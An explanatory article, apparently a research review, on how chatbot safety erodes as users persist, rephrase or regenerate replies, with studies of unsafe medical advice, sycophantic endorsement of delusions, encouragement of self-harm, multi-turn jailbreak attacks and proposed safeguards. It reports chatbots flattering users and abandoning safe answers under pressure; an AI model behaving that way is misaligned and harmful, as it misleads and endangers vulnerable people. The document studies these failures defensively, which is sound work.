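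The first reply did not reliably predict how safe the rest of the conversation would be. GPT-5.4 Mini gave more unsafe first replies than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 71% of its conversations that began with a safe reply later turned unsafe, compared with 96% of Gemini's.

GPT-4o raised few false alarms as a judge. The two physicians labeled 400 of the conversations themselves, settling disagreements by discussion, and confirmed 531 of the 541 replies that GPT-4o had labeled unsafe. GPT-4o missed more unsafe replies than it wrongly flagged. It found an unsafe reply in 66.0% of these conversations, compared with 70.5% for the physicians.

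The definition of "unsafe" is easier to dispute. A reply that names a standard antibiotic while urging the user to go to hospital counts as unsafe, although the user could find the same fact elsewhere. Jamil and Schmitt respond that a reply should be judged by whether it makes a declared plan easier to carry out. They did not measure whether anyone would act on the replies. The percentages also depend on the settings. In an earlier run with less uniform settings, the share of GPT-5.4 conversations with an unsafe reply was 15 percentage points higher.

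### Why the hazard rose and then fell

The hazard doubled at the second message, and much of the rise probably came from the new wording. Among conversations that had begun safely, 80% turned unsafe immediately when the user mentioned what someone with a similar illness had received, compared with 76% when the user asked an educational question and 22% when the user asked what to get from a pharmacy. The severity of the illness made less difference. After a safe start, 58% of life-threatening cases and 66% of serious but not life-threatening ones went on to an unsafe reply.

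The experiment does not test how a model answers the second question when it comes first. In a new conversation, a chatbot could properly answer a general question about which antibiotics doctors use for sinus infections. The answer becomes dangerous here because the user has just said they plan to act on it. Jamil and Schmitt suggest that later replies take too little account of what the user said at the start. If so, many of these failures came from losing track of the user's intention, which a model could do without giving way to pressure.

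By the third message the hazard had fallen to 16.6%, largely because the conversations most likely to produce an unsafe reply had already done so. Grok 4.3 and the two Claude models made up 42% of the conversations that began safely, but 61% of those that reached the third message without an unsafe reply. If each model's hazard had stayed at its second-message level, this change in the mix of models would have lowered the overall hazard from 53.7% to about 45%.

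The rest of the fall happened within the models, and every model had a lower hazard at the third message than at the second. The same selection applies to individual cases, since a model that refuses an indirect question about one illness will often refuse the next question about it. The third reply was unsafe in 12% of cases when the second had been safe, 37% when it had been leaky and 74% when it had been unsafe.

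Selection does not explain the whole decline, though. The script continued even after an unsafe reply, so all 2,915 conversations that had begun safely received the third message. In this same group, the share of unsafe replies still fell from 54% at the second message to 43% at the third. Educational questions produced an unsafe reply 76% of the time as the second message but 48% as the third. That comparison is rough because the two figures cover different cases, but some models may have become more cautious in their replies. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 told the user, "You're asking the same question a third way".

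### Why simple formulas miss the risk

Someone who knew only the rate for first replies might use the formula for independent attempts. It predicts that

1 − (1 − 0.264)³ = 60%

of conversations would contain an unsafe reply. The true figure was 71.6%, because the second message was far more dangerous than the first.

Using the separate rates for the three messages, which were 26.4%, 63.0% and 53.1%, gives

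1 − (1 − 0.264) × (1 − 0.630) × (1 − 0.531) = 87%.

This estimate is too high because unsafe replies cluster in the same conversations, and a conversation with several of them counts only once. Repeating the calculation for each model and averaging the results gives 82%, so differences between models explain only part of the error.

As users persisted, the share with an unsafe reply rose from 26.4% to 71.6% because their messages changed, and chance had almost no effect. Jamil and Schmitt set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider supported it, so a user who pressed regenerate after a refusal would usually have received much the same refusal.

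### When the chatbot changes back

Some models returned to a safe answer after an unsafe one. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 did so about half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 9% of the time.

In one of the recoveries, the user had a tooth infection that had spread to the neck. Claude Opus 4.6 first refused to name an antibiotic and told the user to go to an emergency room. When the user asked the same thing "hypothetically", it listed several antibiotics with strong warnings. At the third request it refused again and asked what was keeping the user from going to hospital. But it also pointed out that it had already given the names, and the user could scroll up and read them.

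A user who stops at the first welcome answer never sees the recovery. If all 4,000 simulated users had stopped at their first unsafe reply, the models would have written 8,307 replies instead of 12,000, and 34% of them would have been unsafe instead of 47%. The same 71.6% of users would have received unsafe guidance. The models would have looked safer because one unsafe reply usually led to another in these conversations, so stopping early removes many unsafe replies. If the replies had been independent, stopping early would not have changed the failure rate.

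### The hazard over longer conversations

Three messages are too few to show what happens in a long argument. Li and colleagues challenged a correct answer with up to eight messages, and the failures came mostly in the later rounds. Statistical models that allowed the risk to accelerate predicted the timing of failures best. A program that estimated the chance of failure over the next two rounds gave advance warning in 76% of the conversations that failed and false alarms in 19% of those that did not.

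Li and colleagues found that abrupt changes in meaning between consecutive user messages were the strongest sign of trouble. On their scale, 0 means that two messages have the same meaning and 1 means that they are unrelated. For GPT-4o, a one-point increase was associated with a hazard about 4.7 times as high.

The study's finding that a large total change over the conversation protects a model is less secure. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, which could make change look protective. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the study's report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed early, after a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations typically lasted almost the full eight. The study covers only questions with a definite right answer, scripted challenges and models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

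*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports a different pattern. It adapts the marshmallow test, an experiment on whether children would wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, a model could "eat the marshmallow" for one point or keep waiting for two. The model ate in about one in six of the 84,540 runs. The risk was highest at the first step, at 6.2%, and averaged less than 1% per step afterwards.

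The models behind that average differed widely. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk of giving in throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give in early, and Llama 3.1 8B had a second period of high risk near the end. The odds of giving in at any step were also almost nine times as high for a model instructed to play a child as for one instructed to play an adult.

Nobody argued with the models in the marshmallow task, and eating a marshmallow is harmless, so the figures provide little evidence about how models respond to a persistent user. But the models failed at different points under identical conditions, so a developer who wants to know whether the tenth objection is more dangerous than the second will have to measure it on the specific model and kind of conversation.

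### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published four results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, that bear on longer conversations.

| Test | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | Appropriate replies | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm | Scenarios with appropriate behaviour | 86% |
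| Real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, begun by older Claude models | Appropriate continuations | 91% |
| Real conversations in which an older model may have been sycophantic | Appropriate changes of course | 10% |

The 1.4% failure rate used in earlier sections comes from the first row. The two tests differ in several ways, so the drop from 98.6% to 86% does not by itself show that the model weakens as a conversation goes on. The conversations varied in urgency, and the graders also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so a scenario could fail without containing a harmful reply. A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 1.4% chance of failing, about 86% of 11-reply conversations would contain no failures.

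The continuation test results are another reason for caution. Opus 4.5 scored better on this test than on the simulated scenarios, even though Anthropic considers it harder because the model has to continue a conversation that has already gone wrong.

The single-message scores were almost no indication of how much two models differed on the conversation tests. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages, only 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.5. It scored 56% on the simulated conversations, 30 points below Opus 4.5, and 36% on the continuations, 55 points below.

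The 10% for sycophancy is harder to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without picking out those with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic still concludes that all its models have much room for improvement. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushback, sometimes to a degree users could find excessive. In simulated conversations that started from scratch, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 seems to have been much better at avoiding flattery than at stopping once an earlier model had started.

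OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, a chatbot correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations. The company had chosen conversations that were likely to cause failures, which makes the result more impressive. But the text of the announcement does not specify whether the figure refers to whole conversations or individual replies. If 95% of conversations were free of failures, a similar conversation would have up to a 5% chance of containing one. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were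 independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one failure.

The same announcement gives a score of 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a rise from 87.4% to 93.3% on another benchmark, which tests replies to people who express an intention to harm themselves. Scores improved on all these tests, but the difference between scores on two different tests would not measure the effect of conversation length.

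Later models have not improved steadily on every measure. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns, though its replies were sometimes too long and too detailed.

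Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. The system prompt used on Claude's own website improved its handling of both single requests and longer conversations. Jamil and Schmitt tested their eight models without a system prompt, so people using the companies' own apps may receive fewer unsafe replies than they found.

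OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes tests much closer to the problem that *TAF-MED* exposed. The tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models, both with and without a safeguard that adds safety signals from the user's other conversations.

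The same card includes a test that measures cumulative risk directly. Automated attackers try to get around the model's training and obtain dangerous help over several turns, adjusting their approach to the model's answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n, and OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes as n grows. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models. A developer could apply the same pass rule to a simulated user who is instead frightened and keeps asking whether their family is plotting against them.

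## Who keeps asking a chatbot, and why

In most of the tests described so far, researchers decided when to stop asking. Real users stop when they get what they want, which may be relief from anxiety, confirmation of a belief, or a plan approved or worked out. The same question can serve any of these aims. An anxious person who asks whether their family is plotting against them hopes to hear no, and stops at the first calming answer. Someone who already believes in the plot stops at the first yes, and someone who wants to confront the family tonight stops when the chatbot helps them decide what to say.

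The comparison with optional stopping works best when a user rejects the usual answer, wants a rare one, and stops asking once they get it. Often, none of these conditions holds for anxious users.

### Asking until the anxiety falls

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have obsessions, which are unwanted, distressing thoughts, and compulsions, which are things they do to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. In an article for the International OCD Foundation, the psychologist Jordan Karr describes a cycle in which the relief is brief, the sense of threat returns, and the person feels driven to ask again, hoping that this time the reassurance will last. Karr adds that everyone needs reassurance once in a while and that it can help people move on.

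Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain the cycle in terms of learning. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. If they put up with the uncertainty long enough, they learn that the disaster they predicted does not happen. A reassuring answer ends the uncertainty before the person can learn this, so the fear remains, and the relief encourages them to ask again.

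Friends and relatives usually limit the cycle of reassurance because they hesitate, get tired or refuse. A chatbot can address the exact fear instantly and with apparent certainty, at any hour and as often as the user asks. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a user can rephrase the question and regenerate the reply "until the answer matches the doubt". Their account is a set of hypotheses, since no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. They also expect a chatbot that hedges more to do less damage.

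Some people with OCD recognise the habit in themselves. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts from a Reddit community for people with OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions involving AI, 35 described obsessions about it, such as a fear that it will destroy the world, and 38 discussed other matters, with some posts falling into more than one group. People used chatbots to seek reassurance, to confess, and to have decisions made for them. Several had turned to a chatbot to spare their family or friends. One poster suspected their friends now thought they were better because the questions had stopped.

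Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned "AI" or "ChatGPT", took the ones Reddit ranked as most relevant, and classified them alone, so the 31 posts do not mean that 31% of people with OCD use chatbots this way. The posters' experiences differed. One wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral, while another had become more anxious since they started using ChatGPT for reassurance. One poster said ChatGPT had eventually refused to keep reassuring them, and another said AI had encouraged their compulsions.

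*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) is a case report on a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest and whether a graduate school would accept her. She could go days without using it when little in her life was uncertain, but she used it several times a day during a breakup or an application. Asking for predictions about her applications made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. Armstrong writes that there was "no stopping point", whereas people close to her might have noticed the pattern or grown tired of it.

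This patient knew that chatbots flatter people. She told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" She found a reply more credible when it began with a warning that it would be hard to read. Someone who simply stops at a welcome answer would not question it like this. But she was relying on the chatbot to judge its own answers, and a model that flatters people may well do so again when questioned.

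Optional stopping explains little of the harm in such cases. Suppose nine out of ten replies calm an anxious user. The user then needs only 1.1 replies on average each time the doubt arises. If it returns three times a day, the user still reads about 100 replies a month. All of them may be accurate, as when the chatbot explains that nobody catches HIV from a door handle. A grader would then find nothing wrong with any of them, and the per-response failure rate would be zero. To detect this problem, a developer would have to count how often the user comes back.

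The comparison fits better when the user rejects any answer that leaves doubt. Zaboski and colleagues note that people with OCD escalate their requests when a response doesn't seem certain enough. If only one chatbot reply in five rules out a danger completely, and the rest call it extremely unlikely, a user who wants complete certainty will need five replies on average. A chatbot that expresses uncertainty honestly could therefore keep this user asking for longer.

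Coming back so often also exposes anxious users to rare bad replies. If one reply in 100 wrongly confirmed the fear, someone who read 100 replies a month would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Because this user hoped to hear that the fear was unfounded, the bad reply would probably prompt more questions instead of ending the search.

### Asking until a belief is confirmed

A user who believes in the plot and wants the chatbot to agree has to ask repeatedly only if it usually disagrees. In the most detailed records of people who became deluded while using chatbots, the chatbots often agreed with them.

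Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families reported it. One had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had long discussions about whether the AI was conscious.

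The researchers defined 28 things a message might do and had a Gemini model label every message. To check the labels, people read a sample of 560 messages and agreed with the model on 78% of them. Most disagreements were false alarms by the model. The table shows how common some kinds of chatbot message were and how many of the model's labels people confirmed.

| What the chatbot's message did | Average share of a user's chatbot messages | Labels confirmed by people |
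|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user's views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

Moore and colleagues count affirmation, claims of grand significance, restatement and three rarer behaviours as sycophancy. They give the sycophantic share of chatbot messages as more than 70% in one passage of their paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because many of the labels were wrong and restating what someone has said can be good listening.

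Endorsing a delusion is the behaviour closest to harmful validation. If each message had an independent 29.4% chance of doing so, it would take 3.4 messages on average to get an endorsement. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, as the check suggests, it would still take fewer than five. It probably took fewer messages in conversations about the delusion itself, because the 29.4% average also covers everyday conversations. Users could therefore get agreement without much persistence. The simulated users of Chandra and colleagues also became certain of false claims without ever rejecting an answer.

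Moore and colleagues' analysis may miss some persistence, however. When a ChatGPT user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message, the exported file keeps both versions as separate branches. Moore and colleagues analyzed only one branch, the current one if the file marked it and otherwise the longest. If a user regenerated a careful reply until the chatbot agreed, the analysis would normally include the agreement and leave out the rejected replies, so the chatbot would seem to have agreed at once.

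The users also kept talking after the chatbot agreed, rather than stopping at the first yes. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that gave the user's ideas grand significance than after other messages at the same relative point. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. These correlations suggest that agreement often encouraged people to continue, though an absorbing topic could have produced both the praise and the longer conversations.

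Newer models agree with delusions less readily, which makes the comparison with optional stopping more useful. In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving mental health problems such as psychosis and mania. The earlier version behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version did so in 92%. Suppose, for illustration, that these percentages were the chances of a good reply each time a user asked, and that replies were independent.

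| Times the user asks | Chance of at least one bad reply, earlier version | Chance of at least one bad reply, updated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 34% |

Asking five times instead of once makes a bad reply 1.4 times as likely with the earlier version and about four times as likely with the updated one. The updated version is safer for everyone, but a much larger share of its remaining risk falls on people who persist. The risk in ordinary use should be lower than this example suggests, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and counted any departure from the desired behaviour, harmful or not.

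### Fifty requests for a reality check

For a couple of years, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had asked ChatGPT ordinary questions, such as whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025, according to NPR (2026), he asked it about the number pi, and the conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT was soon telling him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. He came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet.

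The conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times story reprinted by DT Next, reports that Brooks had doubts and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and that Google's Gemini chatbot helped him stop believing the delusion.

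Unlike a user who wants a yes, Brooks kept asking after ChatGPT had already agreed with him, in case it was wrong. Asking repeatedly should help someone in this position. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of admitting that the formula was worthless, 50 requests would produce at least one such reply 99.5% of the time. Fifty reassurances in a row would be unlikely if the chance of an honest answer were above about 6%.

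Brooks's questions were a poor test because it seems ChatGPT would have called the formula real whether it was or not. It had also spent days developing the theory with him, and models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Brooks got the no he needed when he switched to Gemini, which had taken no part in that conversation.

### Asking for permission or practical help

Someone who wants help with a dangerous plan resembles the experimenter more closely. Developers train chatbots to refuse many of these requests, so the answer the user wants is less common, and the user can act once they get it. In Jamil and Schmitt's tests with invented patients, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 26% after one request for medicine to 72% after three. But every invented patient asked three times, so the tests could not measure how many real people would.

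Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another.

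These percentages come from very few people. Only three of the 19 users sent five or more messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two sent that many about violence. The 9.9% may also be too high, because when people checked ten of the labels for facilitating self-harm, they confirmed only three. The researchers looked at what the chatbot wrote soon after each message, but they did not measure how often users asked again after the chatbot had discouraged them.

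That question also matters in a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had used ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI has reportedly responded that ChatGPT directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

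Even if that count is right, it covers only the safe replies, and a single harmful one could matter more than all of them. Judging how well the safeguards worked would also require knowing how many replies were harmful, when they came, and what the user asked after each referral. The family's allegation about blocking raises a separate issue, because a referral leaves the user free to continue the conversation.

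In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that its design is defective because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

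### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It counted both users and messages.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

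The first column counts users and the second counts messages, so someone who sends 200 messages about suicide in a week counts once in the first and 200 times in the second. The criteria for suicide risk also differ. A user counts only if a conversation contains explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while a message counts if it contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

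Dividing the message column by the user column gives a rough idea of how often the affected users raise the subject. For emotional attachment, 0.03% divided by 0.15% is one-fifth. If the average ChatGPT user sent 50 messages a week (OpenAI's announcement does not give the actual average), the average user with signs of attachment would send ten messages showing it. The same division for suicide risk gives one-third, but that is probably too high because the criterion for messages is broader than the one for users.

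Even an exact average would hide the most persistent people. If 1,000 users send 10,000 such messages between them, each may have sent ten, or 990 may have sent one each while the other ten sent 901 each. A safeguard that acts after 20 messages would affect nobody in the first case and ten people in the second.

The estimates cover signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI calls them its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially. It also accepts some false alarms to find more real cases. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate test may flag more people who don't have it than people who do.

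### Whether persistence causes the harm

No published figures appear to show how often distressed users ask again after an unwelcome answer. Anthropic's finding that people push back in 21% of conversations about relationships covers everyone who wanted advice, and most of them were probably not in distress. OpenAI's estimates do not show what users did after a reply.

The chat logs could supply some of the missing numbers. Ten of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study shared ChatGPT's official data files, which contain about 90% of the study's messages and record regenerated replies and edited questions as branches. Researchers could count how often a branch began after a careful reply and how often the next version agreed with the user. The results would describe only a few people, all of whom had been harmed, so researchers would need similar files from users who had not been.

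Such counts would not show whether persistence harms people or is a sign that they are already unwell. Severe anxiety makes people seek reassurance, so the most frequent askers would tend to be the most anxious even if the chatbot's answers had no effect on them. Armstrong's patient used ChatGPT more when her life was uncertain, which fits this explanation, but she also lost confidence in her own writing, which fits the idea that the habit harmed her. Armstrong makes no claim about cause, and Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or measures of their users' health over time.

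Brooks's case is some evidence that a person can become deluded without an earlier mental illness. But people with no history of mental illness can still develop one, and a single case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Experiments could separate the two explanations. Zaboski and colleagues propose keeping the source of reassurance the same while varying its properties, such as how certain it sounds, to test whether those properties reduce what patients learn from facing their fears. They also expect the purpose of a patient's AI use to predict outcomes better than its frequency, and say that the opposite result would weaken the case for their approach.

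If repeated reassurance makes anxiety worse, a chatbot could help the user directly by no longer giving it. If the repeated asking is only a symptom, refusing further requests would not treat the illness, but noticing the pattern could still help identify someone who needs care.

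## Safeguards within a conversation

If 1.4% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and the replies are independent, a user who asks 50 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A developer can lower the 51% chance by making harmful replies rarer or by preventing the 50 attempts from being independent chances.

### Checking replies before the user sees them

One method is to have a second model check each reply and to generate a new one whenever the checker flags a reply as harmful. Suppose the checker approves every safe reply and misses 10% of harmful ones. The failure rate then falls from 1.4% to about 0.14%, and a user needs about 490 attempts instead of 50 to have an even chance of getting a harmful reply.

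More generally, let b be the share of harmful replies before checking, and let the checker approve a share m of harmful replies and a share g of safe ones. The failure rate after checking is

bm ÷ (bm + (1 − b)g).

In other words, checking multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by m/g, which is one-tenth in this example.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol tested a version in which several checkers vote on each reply. They gave GPT-4o mini a math problem it almost always solved, then insisted on a particular wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 tries. When six copies of the same model voted, 15.6% of the 1,000 approved replies were wrong, and an approved reply cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predicted and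 measured results fit a threshold of three. In a second test, with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, checking reduced the share of replies that leaked a password from 22% to 3.2%.

The checkers of the math problem saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not influence them. Harmful validation is harder to check this way because whether "Yes, that fits" is dangerous depends on what the user said before. But a checker that reads the user's arguments may be swayed by them too.

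Shared mistakes limit the value of extra checkers, as they do with repeated replies. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful replies and both must approve, they miss 1% together when their mistakes are independent and 10% when their mistakes are identical. Watts and Sokol estimate how much partly shared mistakes add to the cost of checking. For the math problem, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would add 3.8 times the price of an unchecked reply if all wrong replies were equally easy to catch, but 9.9 times that price given the differences they measured. They also prove that a developer can make the failure rate as low as they like if some safe reply has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, though they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for every possible reply.

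This method is a form of optional stopping, because the system keeps drawing replies until the checkers approve one. That is dangerous for a question the chatbot usually answers badly. If 99% of replies to some wording are harmful and a checker misses 10% of those, the system will end up sending a harmful reply 91% of the time. If it sent a prewritten careful reply after the first rejection, it would send a harmful one 9.9% of the time.

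### Giving the same answer every time

A developer can also make the regenerate button return the same answer, without changing the failure rate. The user's risk then stays at 1.4%, even after 50 presses.

Setting the temperature to zero would come close to making the chatbot give identical replies to identical prompts, but it would also change how the chatbot writes. *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) describes a method that keeps the usual variety. For each possible next token, the software adds a random number to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is picked with exactly its original probability. Software normally draws new random numbers for every reply, but this method reuses the old ones, so identical prompts get identical replies.

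If a company used the same random numbers for every user, a harmful reply to a common prompt would reach everyone who sent it. Giving each user a separate set would avoid this. If 1,000 users then asked the same question and pressed regenerate 50 times, about 14 would see a harmful reply, compared with about 506 if every press produced a new reply. The per-response failure rate would average 1.4% in both cases.

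However, those 14 users would see the harmful reply every time and might take the repetition as confirmation. Someone who asks five times to check whether the chatbot is reliable would learn no more than from asking once. The product could reduce both problems by stating that it is showing the same reply again.

Reusing random numbers gives little protection against a user who rewords the question. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of continuing "What you describe" with "confirms", and a more insistent wording raises this to 10%. If each reply uses fresh random numbers, a user who tries both wordings has a 10.9% chance of seeing "confirms" at least once. Reusing the numbers can reduce this only to 10%, because the second wording has a 10% chance on its own. No method of linking the replies can bring the user's risk below that of the riskiest wording they try, unless it also changes the probabilities.

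The experiments showed modest gains for rewording. De Mijolla and colleagues gave several small models 300 questions and a paraphrase of each, then scored how similar each pair of replies was. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average score rose from 85.6 to 87.4. They did not test whether the two replies reached the same conclusion, which is what matters to the frightened user.

A second method in the same paper does change the probabilities. Another model paraphrases the user's prompt several times, the chatbot processes every version, and the software combines the results with a geometric mean, so a token needs some support under every wording. If "confirms" has a 28% chance under one wording and 0.1% under four others, its combined chance is about 0.3%. With both methods, the similarity score was 89.7. But the chatbot needs several times as much computation, and the protection disappears if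 the paraphrases keep the slant of the original.

### Training models for longer conversations

Training can make the model itself more resistant to persistence. *SaFeR-Steer* trained two small models that handle images and text, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models first learned from examples of safe and helpful dialogues, then practised against an automated attacker that adapted to their answers. The score for each practice dialogue was

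λ × (lowest reply score) + (1 − λ) × (average reply score),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose nine replies score 1 and one scores 0. Their average is 0.9, but with λ at 0.5 the dialogue scores only 0.45. The training therefore penalises a single bad reply heavily, much as the measure of cumulative risk does.

| Result in test dialogues | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
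| At least one unsafe reply | 82% | 32% | 68% | 28% |
| Estimated chance of staying safe through eight turns | 6% | 68% | 13% | 71% |
| Final reply unsafe | 56% | 3% | 44% | 3% |

For the smaller model, the second row corresponds to an average hazard of about 30% per turn before training and 5% after it.

Most of this improvement depended on training with whole dialogues. The smaller model originally passed the safety test in 12.6% of multi-turn dialogues. Training on single-turn examples raised this to 21.8%, training on multi-turn examples to 41.6%, and adding practice against the attacker to 55.5%. The special scoring formula accounted for about 4.5 percentage points.

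After training, attacks still succeeded more often in longer dialogues. On a separate benchmark, attacks on the trained 3B model succeeded in 6% of two-turn dialogues and 21% of eight-turn dialogues, compared with 26% and 34% for the untrained model. The attackers wanted help with harmful acts, and a language model graded the replies, so the results may not apply to a frightened user who wants agreement.

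Another approach, consistency training, aims to reduce the advantage a user gains by rewording. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first recorded a model's answers to plain questions. They then added a user's opinion to each question, such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to give its original answer. A second version trained the model to match its original internal activity instead of its original words. In tests where the user suggested a wrong answer, the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion on 49% of questions before the second kind of training and 64% after. Both versions also reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

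This training works only if the original answer is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and they left out harmful requests that the model already answered when asked plainly. In their experiments on harmful requests, the first version cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked dangerous. All these tests used single prompts. A model that treats every wording alike could still give a harmful reply 1.4% of the time, and the chance of getting at least one would grow as a user kept asking.

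A user who disagrees with a chatbot is sometimes right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to tell which were right.

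The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence, and a third method made one model slightly easier to mislead. In a conversation, an objection comes after the question and the first answer. The tests were multiple-choice and did not involve a conversation, but they suggest that developers should include late objections in the training.

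*Position* (2026), which argues for making models more consistent, notes that the training can also amplify sycophancy in models that researchers have deliberately made sycophantic.

A model may need time to think before it can tell a good objection from mere pressure. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, making it less likely to give in also makes it less likely to correct its own mistakes. When it has enough room to reason, reducing one tendency no longer reduces the other, and pushback leads to more corrections than errors. The paper recommends reporting both how often a model gives in and how often it corrects itself. A developer who reported only the first rate could make a model look better by training it never to change its mind.

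### Responding to repeated questions

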